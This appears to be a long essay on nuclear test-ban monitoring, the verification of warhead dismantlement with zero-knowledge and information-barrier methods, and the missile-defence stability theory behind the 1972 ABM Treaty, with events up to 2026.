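Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The protection gap had lasted about ten years, counting from the Rainier test. The next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, still allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield at Hiroshima, even though seismologists could monitor much smaller ones.

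Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how the limit was chosen. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but overnight the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The higher limit interfered less with American weapons plans. The treaty also did not take effect until 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger weapons first.

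In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan was central to the dispute. By the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which would imply a yield of about 470 kilotons under the Nevada formula. American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that they needed a correction, but its size was uncertain. Even with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than the random error expected if all the tests had been legal.

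The treaty provided for an exchange of data on past tests to settle the correction, but only on ratification. The United States put off ratification, partly because some senators doubted that it could measure Soviet tests, and so it went without the data that would have reduced their doubts. The exchange took place in 1988, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

### A ban at zero and the network that monitors it

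The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States had turned to maintaining its warheads without tests. No network can detect the smallest explosions, so governments had to decide that a worldwide ban mattered more than very small hidden tests.

The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send it on request. The full design also includes 11 stations that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that listen for very low-pitched sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. In Eurasia and North America, the primary seismic network can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25. It would easily detect a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock, which has a magnitude of 4.5, but might miss the same explosion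 in a large cavity, where the magnitude is 2.6.

Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the system, said it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had detected all six North Korean tests (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). Its detection of the first test, in 2006, is encouraging because that explosion was probably smaller than a kiloton. But North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would detect a test that a country carefully tried to hide.

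Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified the treaty, but that it still isn't in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but nobody can demand one until it comes into force.

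### The accusations of 2026

In October 2025 President Trump called for the United States to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American official, accused China of carrying out a test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal of an explosion. He also repeated an accusation that Russia had broken its own halt to testing. China and Russia deny the charges. Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, said it had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

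A second American official, Christopher Yeaw, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* from TASS, the Russian state news agency. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, studied satellite images and found no conclusive evidence either way, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест*.

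Magnitude alone can't show whether the event was a nuclear test. If the formula for eastern Kazakhstan also held at the Chinese site and for such small events, which is doubtful, a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to an explosion of about five tonnes packed tightly in rock, or about 1.6 kilotons if a cavity reduced the seismic signal seventy-fold. A test of a few hundred tonnes, the size that DiNanno said China had prepared for, would fit if the signal was reduced about twenty-fold. A few tonnes of conventional explosive set off without a cavity would also fit.

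Yeaw argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if its rivals could run useful tests below the detection limit while it ran none. This is a reasonable worry, but renewed American testing might make the disadvantage worse. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so if every country resumed testing, China would probably learn more than the United States.

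The accusations have also revived research on detecting decoupled tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives, meant to help seismologists recognise the kind of test China is accused of hiding. Project Cowboy had begun the same work in 1960.

### Whether doubt was a pretext

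Van der Vink and Paine argue that politics blocked a complete test ban and that the ban's opponents misused technical doubts. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a ban. Their account of the 1980s is still convincing, because an administration that cared mainly about verification would have hurried to get the Soviet data.

The same charge is harder to prove for 1959. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a suggestion that the United States would be in a "far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over controls than over their link with disarmament, which shows that someone was thinking about whom the public would blame. But at the same meeting James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, explained that the new data were much more reliable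 than the Rainier data. He seems to have believed it, and Bethe's part in presenting the cavity theory also suggests that the doubts were sincere.

Better detection brought the sides closer, but slowly. As Vela's results came in, the United States cut the number of inspections it demanded by about half. In March 1962, however, the State Department still saw no reason in a joint technical report with Britain to drop the demand for international control (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*). Detection became good enough in the late 1960s, but a comprehensive treaty was still almost thirty years away.

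The limits in the treaties also depended more on politics than on seismology, and governments accepted some uncertainty when they wanted an agreement. The 1974 limit was far above the smallest tests scientists could monitor, and the 1996 limit was below them. The 1963 treaty mostly covered places where tests were easy to detect, but it also included outer space, where an American panel had warned the year before that tests would be difficult to detect.

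Vela's research would have been most useful a few years earlier. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a comprehensive ban, and by 1963 the remaining dispute was over a handful of inspections. If seismologists had discovered the surface-wave method by 1958, supporters of a ban could have answered most of the technical objections. A few million dollars a year in the early 1950s might have been enough to fund that research. But better detection could not have won over the Joint Chiefs, who wanted underground tests to continue so that they could improve the American arsenal.

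## Verifying disarmament without revealing warhead designs

A seismometer can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but it can't show whether a country has dismantled a warhead. To check that, inspectors have to take measurements close to the weapon, and its owner does not want them to learn how it works.

Without such a check, a government that had promised to scrap 1,000 warheads could take apart convincing fakes and hide the real ones. Warhead authentication is the task of telling the two apart. The best evidence that a warhead is real is the amount, shape and composition of the plutonium or uranium inside, which is also what weapon designers most want to keep secret. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, warn that leaked design details could help other countries or groups build or improve a bomb. An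 enemy could also use them to model the owner's weapons, which might weaken the owner's confidence in its deterrent. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many experts argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing such information.

Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and submarines, which are hard to hide. These limits don't cover warheads in storage or most short-range weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) estimates that the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, with only about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. Hidden warheads also matter more as arsenals shrink, since a hundred extra weapons add 2.5% to a stock of 4,000 but double a stock of 100.

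### Attributes, templates and information barriers

Any measuring instrument has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host, which owns the warheads, must be sure the instrument won't reveal secrets. The inspectors must be sure that it works and that the host hasn't tampered with it, even though the host will probably keep it between inspections.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) compares the attribute and template methods. With the attribute method, the two parties agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the instrument reports only whether the object has them. Governments have usually preferred this method, mainly because it can work without any classified objects present. But it is hard to agree on properties that identify a warhead, and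 once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly what will pass. If the threshold is 2 kilograms and the real weapon contains 4, the host could present half the plutonium and keep the rest.

The template method compares each object with a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine, so removing half the plutonium would show up as a difference. But inspectors need a trustworthy reference for every type of warhead, and the comparison uses much more detailed measurements, which are more dangerous if they leak.

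For decades, the usual safeguard for either method was an information barrier. The instrument measures the secret properties, a computer analyses them, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. Both parties have to trust the computer. A hidden circuit could show green for every object, or store the secrets for the inspectors to collect later. Modern chips contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, and Kowitt and colleagues point out that these are far too small to check with X-ray imaging. Some researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, whose larger parts are easier to examine, but somebody would still have to check the software.

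### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK-Norway exercises

The most serious attempt to put these ideas into practice began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had surplus plutonium from weapons, much of it still in secret shapes. IAEA inspectors normally measured civilian material directly, but they could not do this with bomb parts. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let the two countries place this material under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, with no right to take it back for weapons.

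The partners chose the attribute method. An instrument behind an information barrier would confirm that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium met a minimum mass, and that its mixture of isotopes was within agreed limits. These checks would not have shown that the material came from a particular warhead, or from any warhead.

Between 1999 and 2001 the partners also negotiated a model legal agreement. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think it could still serve as the basis for future agreements. Work at the first facilities was well advanced, and the IAEA's governing board was looking forward to the task. Both countries then elected new leaders, and Shea, who had headed the IAEA office responsible, recalled that the new governments decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The initiative ended in 2002, before either country had placed any material under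 the agreement.

Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify another country's disarmament. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and British specialists playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock weapon that contained a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, tested ways of letting foreign inspectors into a sensitive site. Engineers from both countries also built an information barrier together.

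The exercises produced workable procedures for escorting visitors, sealing containers and tracking them from room to room. They also showed that a non-nuclear country can take part without learning how to build a bomb, which matters because a large disarmament treaty would need the confidence of more than two governments. But the exercises used a cobalt source, so they couldn't show whether an instrument would tell a real warhead from a good fake.

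### How to compare warheads without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting an equal but secret number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice, which gives him good reason to trust the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob still doesn't know what that number was.

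The same three scientists applied the idea to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A machine fires neutrons through an object at an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors would normally record an image of the inside, much like an X-ray. The method cancels this secret image by loading its negative into the detectors beforehand.

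Suppose one detector would count 10,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets 4,000 of them through. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads the detector with the missing 6,000 counts. The 4,000 neutrons that pass through the warhead bring the total to 10,000, the same as with no object in the beam. Every detector in the array has its own preload, so all of them should read about 10,000, and the image is blank.

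The readings vary a little because neutrons arrive at random. For counts like these, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count:

√10,000 = 100

About two-thirds of readings from a genuine warhead should therefore fall between 9,900 and 10,100. If someone has removed material, so that the object lets 4,600 neutrons through, the detector reads 10,600, which is six standard deviations too high and would almost never happen by chance.

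The random variation could give away the secret. If the preload were always exactly 6,000, only the 4,000 neutrons from the inspection would vary, with a standard deviation of 63. An inspector could then work out the 4,000 from the spread of many readings. The host therefore makes the preload by exposing the detector to neutrons, so that it varies at random as well. The variances sum to 4,000 + 6,000 = 10,000, and the standard deviation is 100 regardless of the warhead's design.

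A dishonest host could prepare a preload of 5,400 to suit a fake that lets 4,600 neutrons through. To prevent this, the host has to supply two preloaded arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which to put behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. The possible readings are:

| | Preload of 6,000 | Preload of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine warhead (4,000 pass)** | 10,000 | 9,400 |
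| **Fake (4,600 pass)** | 10,600 | 10,000 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair the fake with the 5,400 preload, which has a 50% chance. With fresh arrays each time, the chance of escaping all five rounds is 1/32, or about 3%, in line with the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for five rounds. The host might try a compromise preload of 5,700 for both, which gives 9,700 with the genuine warhead and 10,300 with the fake. Each reading is then off by only three standard deviations, but the discrepancy would soon become obvious over several rounds or many detectors.

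Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, which gives the host a selfish reason to be honest. An honest host with well-aligned equipment reveals nothing about the design, but if an array's preload doesn't match the object in front of it, the pattern in the readings reveals something about it.

### The first experiments

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method at Princeton on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed a row of seven detectors behind it. Each detector was a glass tube of gel filled with droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles record the neutron count without electronics that either party could tamper with, although the team used a camera and software to count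 the bubbles.

They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, repeating each measurement ten times. The expected total was 1,191 bubbles per detector. For each arrangement, they calculated how often a genuine item would give readings at least as far from the expected total:

| Arrangement | Probability for a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.47 |
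| Left and right sides swapped | less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The identical item passed easily and three of the fakes clearly failed, but inspectors who rejected only items with a probability below 1% would have accepted the last fake.

Counting more neutrons makes small differences easier to detect. In the earlier example, the fake let through 6% more of the whole beam than the genuine warhead, a difference of six standard deviations with 10,000 expected counts. With 1,000 expected counts, the same fake would produce 1,060, and because the standard deviation would be 32, the difference would be less than two standard deviations. Longer measurements can therefore catch subtler fakes, but they take more of everyone's time at a site where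 the host wants few visitors.

The experiment confirmed the basic physics but used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The evidence about plutonium came from computer simulations. In one, from the 2012 paper, the removal of 800 grams from a simplified warhead core was clearly detectable.

### Finding the first genuine warhead

A template method shows only that two objects match, so it cannot confirm that an object is a warhead unless the reference is known to be one. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and saw no way around this limitation. They point out that a host could declare any number of identical items and pass every test, even if each were equivalent to an empty container.

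The most promising answer is to take the reference from a missile that the inspectors choose without warning. A country that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own forces, and it would need many of them to have much chance of success. If one deployed warhead in ten were fake, the chance that three picked at random were all fake would be only 0.1%. This is good evidence, but it depends on the host letting foreigners remove warheads from working missiles, which is a great deal to ask. Inspectors would then have to keep a reference for each type of warhead under seal for years and have it present at every test.

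Marleau and colleagues also found that secrets could leak by accident. If the beam stopped 10% early, a detector behind a part that should pass 4,000 neutrons would read 9,600, and one behind a part that should pass 7,000 would read 9,300, so the blank image would turn into a faint picture of the warhead. In the worst case, if the beam never came on, the inspectors would see the whole preload. Slight misalignment would outline the edges of parts, and even errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many.

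Inspectors would also want to test whether the equipment can reject a fake, but any rejection reveals some of the preload. The Sandia group suggested shuffling the detectors after each measurement so that nobody would know where each reading came from. Inspectors could still see that some readings were wrong, but they couldn't reconstruct an image. This seems a sensible fix, though the group was not sure that the spread of the readings would be safe to reveal.

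The method is still useful despite these problems, but it needs careful engineering and an agreed source of references before a treaty can rely on it. A government also doesn't need perfect secrecy or certainty if it is willing to accept a small risk in exchange for a large reduction in its rival's arsenal.

### Recent work

The Sandia researchers have since built a system that avoids preloading secrets. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes a detector inside a rotating mask, with the two objects on opposite sides. Wherever one half of the mask is open, the other is closed. Suppose the mask lets through 80% of the radiation from one side and 20% from the other, and each object alone would give 100 counts a second without the mask. The total is 80 + 20 = 100, and it is still 100 after the mask makes half a turn. If one object gives 120 instead, the total varies between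 104 and 116 as the mask turns.

A steady count means that the objects match. Inspectors can examine the whole instrument because it never contains a secret image. In a simplified version, they see only whether the count has crossed an upper or lower limit. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of this kind, and the alarm rates for mismatched objects matched the predictions.

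In August 2025 the team took the neutron and gamma-ray versions of its system to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. The team measured two assemblies that closely resembled the nuclear part of a weapon but had no high explosive. Marleau reports that the data demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. If the team had no identical pair, the plan allowed it to use two measurements of the same object as the matching case, so the test may not show how much ordinary differences between warheads would matter. The system still needs a trusted reference, and small fluctuations could leak information if inspectors kept the data from many measurements.

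A group at MIT developed a different approach, which sends a beam through the warhead and disguises the result with foils of secret thickness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a tweet in which one of the inventors called the 2016 version "the first unspoofable warhead verification system". The claim was premature because nobody had tried the system on a warhead, but the approach has since become more practical.

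Kowitt and colleagues replaced the computer in a related system with about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and neutrons of different energies take different times to reach the detector. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two short periods, one when uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one when it doesn't. With highly enriched uranium, the ratio of the two counts was 0.372, with an uncertainty of 0.008. With depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, it was 0.482, with an uncertainty of 0.016. The difference in standard deviations is:

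(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

The circuit therefore distinguished the two convincingly, but they differ about as much as two uranium samples can. The team has not yet tested it on plutonium, on complicated shapes or against a fake with the right material in the wrong arrangement. The neutron source was unsteady, and the main result comes from the two days when it was steady.

Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the equipment and that the host destroy all but two to look for tampering. With n copies, they put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This assumes that the inspectors would have to alter both surviving copies. If one altered copy is enough to steal a secret, its chance of surviving is 2/n, or 20% for ten copies. The host could reduce that chance by demanding more copies, which is affordable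 because the parts are cheap.

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from China, proposes doing without a template. The team trained a neural network on simulated measurements so that it would recognise a type of warhead it had not seen. If this worked, it would solve the reference problem, but The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the project has cleared only its first hurdle. Because the designs are secret, foreign inspectors could hardly judge whether the simulated warheads resembled real ones, and a neural network is harder to check than 500 electrical parts. The work is still encouraging because scientists in a rival country are building on American ideas about verification, which gives the two sides something to discuss if their governments ever want to.

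Other researchers are working on ways to track warheads between inspections. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents software that would let a country commit to a secret list of its warheads and later prove that it had followed the rules, without revealing the list. The software can detect changes to the records, but inspectors would still have to check that the records match real objects.

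### Spending on weapons and on verification

The United States spends far more on warheads than on stopping their spread or verifying their removal. For fiscal year 2027, the government requested $27.44 billion for "weapons activities", which cover developing, producing and maintaining warheads, and $2.39 billion for nuclear nonproliferation and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The weapons request is about 11.5 times the other. The Department of Energy expects both budgets to grow by about 2% a year until 2031, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

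The weapons request is 35% above the regular budget for 2026. Congress also gave the warhead programme almost $3.9 billion in a separate law, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) includes this money in its 2026 total of $24.2 billion. The request is about 13% above that total. Nonproliferation would get about 1% more.

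Research on warhead verification receives only part of the nonproliferation budget, which pays for six programmes. Individual projects can receive very little. Around 2014, the government promised the Princeton zero-knowledge project $3.5 million over five years. Spending on weapons activities, at the rate requested for 2027, would reach that amount in a little over an hour.

The best-known long-run estimate comes from *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by the nuclear policy analyst Stephen Schwartz. *Atomic Audit* put US spending on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices. Building the bombs accounted for only about 7% of that, while more than half went on the aircraft, missiles, submarines and other forces needed to deliver them. The Defense Department pays for delivery, so the Energy Department's figures leave out most of what the country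 spends on its nuclear forces.

These ratios show what governments have chosen to buy, but they are a poor measure of how much governments neglect protective research. A plutonium factory costs billions even if nobody learns much from it, while the Princeton team could test an important idea with seven detectors and some metal cubes, so equal spending on each would make no sense. The weapons budget also pays for safety devices and for dismantling old warheads, and verification research draws on the weapons laboratories' existing skills and equipment.

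A fairer comparison would be between research budgets. The 2026 research request for stockpile stewardship was larger than the whole nonproliferation budget, most of which isn't for research. These figures don't show how much more money verification could use well. Some of its main difficulties are getting access to real warheads and finding another country to work with, and a bigger grant might not help much with either. But at these prices, a few more trials like the one at Pantex would hardly affect the weapons budget.

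### Methods without a treaty

Critics of this research can fairly say that governments are holding up disarmament, not a lack of instruments. The Trilateral Initiative had a legal agreement and most of the necessary equipment, but two new governments dropped it. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that no country has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement with another country.

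The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, also supports the critics. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors had well-tested methods for checking these limits, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended, but President Trump did not commit to this. He wanted a new agreement that included China, and China refused. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

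The two governments agreed that week to resume high-level military contacts. They also agreed to start new arms control talks quickly, according to *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a new treaty. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would need long, meticulous work by experts, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

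Better neutron detectors would not have saved New START, but the treaty the United States says it wants would be much harder to verify. Thomas DiNanno, the American official who accused China of a secret nuclear test, complained that New START left out Russia's short-range weapons. Many of those warheads are in storage, and the aircraft and missiles that could carry them also have non-nuclear uses, so counting launchers would give little indication of how many warheads there are. If Russia agreed to limit them, inspectors would need to identify the warheads themselves. However, verification can't persuade China to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

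Political will can achieve a good deal without verification. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, each promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and thousands of warheads left active service without waiting for inspectors. But nobody could confirm how many Soviet warheads had been destroyed, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. With tested verification methods, the two governments might have turned their declarations into a treaty while both were willing.

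Such periods may be too short for researchers to start from nothing. In an interview for the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Goldston described his field as "wait and hurry up". He thought that rival countries should develop the equipment together, so that each would know what it was supposed to look like when it arrived. Development can take years even within one country. The American government paid for the first prototype of Sandia's rotating mask in 2016, and the team first tried the system on something resembling a warhead nine years later. That is longer than the good relations that produced the Trilateral Initiative, which lasted only about six years.

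## Missile defence and the theory of strategic stability

Many people have argued that missile defence makes war more likely, even though an interceptor that destroys an incoming warhead looks like an obvious protective technology. Hardly anyone argues this about warhead verification. The case against building missile defences comes from another piece of protective research, a theory American strategists developed around 1960 about when nuclear weapons tempt governments to attack.

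### Stable and unstable balances

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) points out that two countries able to destroy each other are not necessarily safe. In a Western gunfight, either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first survives, so both have a reason to shoot early. If each were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting early. Similarly, a nuclear balance is stable only when both countries have second-strike capability. Strategists usually call this first-strike stability, though they have never agreed on exact definitions.

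Fear makes an unstable balance worse. One government may attack because it expects an attack, and the other may expect one because it knows the first is afraid. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this could happen between two rational players. A balance has crisis stability if leaders would feel little pressure to attack during a confrontation, when they might have only minutes to judge an ambiguous warning.

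The theory has some strange consequences. Schelling wrote that measures against surprise attack aim at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". He compared the people in each country's cities to the hostages that ancient rulers exchanged to guarantee a promise. He doubted that the United States should want to be the only country with submarines nobody could find, because a Soviet government afraid of losing its missiles might fire them early.

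More missiles could be safer than fewer. Suppose the United States needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each Soviet missile has a 50% chance of destroying an American one. To leave fewer than 100, the Soviet Union needs just over 200 missiles if the United States has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Schelling thought the example too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows that disarmament doesn't automatically bring stability.

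By the same reasoning, the value of a defence depends on what it protects. Nobody can hide Chicago or put it in a concrete shelter, and a defence that gave the city an even chance of surviving a large bomb would be a poor one. But a defence that saved a large share of America's bombers and missiles might be enough to deter an attack. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, suggested that helping engineers defend missile sites would be a reason to look more favourably on nuclear testing.

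In that essay, Schelling asked which inventions both superpowers might wish had never happened, such as missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles. Four decades later, Bostrom's idea of differential technological development started from a similar question. Schelling thought that rivals could act on their shared interest without trusting each other, but he warned that the analysis could quickly become outdated. For example, a satellite that provides reassuring warning of attack might help an attacker find targets a year later.

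Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the theory further in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, members of the incoming Kennedy administration, many of whom had been scholars in the same circles, received copies within weeks of the inauguration.

### Why a shield can reward striking first

Suppose that two hostile countries have 1,000 warheads each, and that a surprise attack by either would destroy 850 of the other's. One of them builds 200 interceptors. Each can attack one warhead and stops it with a probability of 0.8. If the enemy fires everything, the interceptors stop, on average:

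200 × 0.8 = 160

The other 840 warheads arrive. But if the defended country attacks first, its enemy has only 150 left to fire back. There are then enough interceptors to send two at 50 of the warheads and one at each of the other 100, so the average number that get through is:

(100 × 0.2) + (50 × 0.2²) = 22

| Warheads fired at the defended country | Arriving without interceptors | Arriving with 200 interceptors |
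|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (full attack) | 1,000 | 840 |
| 150 (retaliation after a first strike) | 150 | 22 |

The defence stops 16% of a full attack but 85% of a "ragged" retaliation, the strategists' term for one weakened by a first strike. The interceptors would therefore be most effective if the government that owned them struck first, even if it had bought them to protect its people.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* gives a simple measure of instability:

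(D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂)

D₁ is the damage a country suffers if it waits and its enemy strikes first, and D₂ is the damage it suffers from retaliation if it strikes first. The lowercase letters are the same quantities for the other country. Each bracket is therefore a country's penalty for waiting.

If damage is measured by the number of warheads that arrive, the interceptors slightly reduce the defended country's penalty for waiting, from 850 to 818. But a country already hit by 150 warheads has little left to lose. Suppose instead that n warheads destroy a share 1 − exp(−n/50) of the country, a formula chosen only for illustration. Without interceptors, the country loses practically everything if it waits and 95% if it strikes first. With them, it still loses practically everything if it waits, but only 36% if it strikes first. The interceptors therefore raise its penalty for waiting from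 5 percentage points to 64. If both countries build such defences, the measure of instability rises from 0.0025 to 0.41.

In peacetime, no sane leader would choose to lose a third of the country. But a leader who believed that an attack was already coming might prefer that to losing everything. The enemy's leaders would understand this, so they would have a reason to fire early too.

They could also build more weapons. Adding 160 warheads to a full attack cancels the average effect of the interceptors, and 54 missiles with three warheads each could carry them. To restore the threat of retaliation, however, the extra warheads have to survive a first strike. 160 is still enough if they are on submarines that the attacker can't find, but the country needs about 1,070 if they are as exposed as its other warheads.

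The defender spends less than the enemy only if 200 interceptors and their radars cost less than the 54 missiles, so each interceptor must cost less than about 27% of the price of a missile. A cautious enemy might assume that every interceptor will work and add 200 warheads. If only half the interceptors work, a full attack would deliver 100 more warheads than if nobody had built a defence.

### How the argument reached Moscow

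In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and its leaders did not consider it provocative. Premier Alexei Kosygin told journalists in London in February 1967 that defensive systems saved lives and did not cause the arms race. That June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, US defence secretary Robert McNamara told him that the United States would respond to Soviet defences by adding offensive weapons. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not.

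Some Soviet scientists had already heard McNamara's argument at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought scientists from both sides together as private individuals since 1957. Some of the Americans worked closely with the armed forces. Amrom Katz, a RAND physicist and expert on aerial and space reconnaissance, attended the conferences in Moscow and London, according to the introduction to Katz's *The Myth of Overkill*. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence. Most of their Soviet colleagues were not persuaded, but the discussions continued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group.

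The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that these contacts changed Soviet policy. He describes the American arms control theorists as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect. In his account, they first persuaded American officials, and their ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the treaty of 1972. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, looked for evidence on the Soviet side and found that scientists who took part in the meetings, such as Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, came to accept the argument and presented it to officials at home.

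In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of accepting the American offer to limit missile defences. His letter shows that the argument had support inside the weapons programme, but it is weaker evidence that Pugwash was responsible, because Sakharov's secret work kept him away from foreign conferences. A physicist who knew how easily extra warheads could overwhelm a defence might have reached the same conclusion without Pugwash.

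### The treaty of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A later agreement cut the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976, after a few months of full operation.

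Protecting missile silos fits Schelling's theory because it helps preserve the ability to retaliate. Protecting the capital fits less well, although it could protect the leaders who would order the retaliation. Both governments could use satellites to check compliance with the treaty, since a nationwide defence would need huge radars that take years to build.

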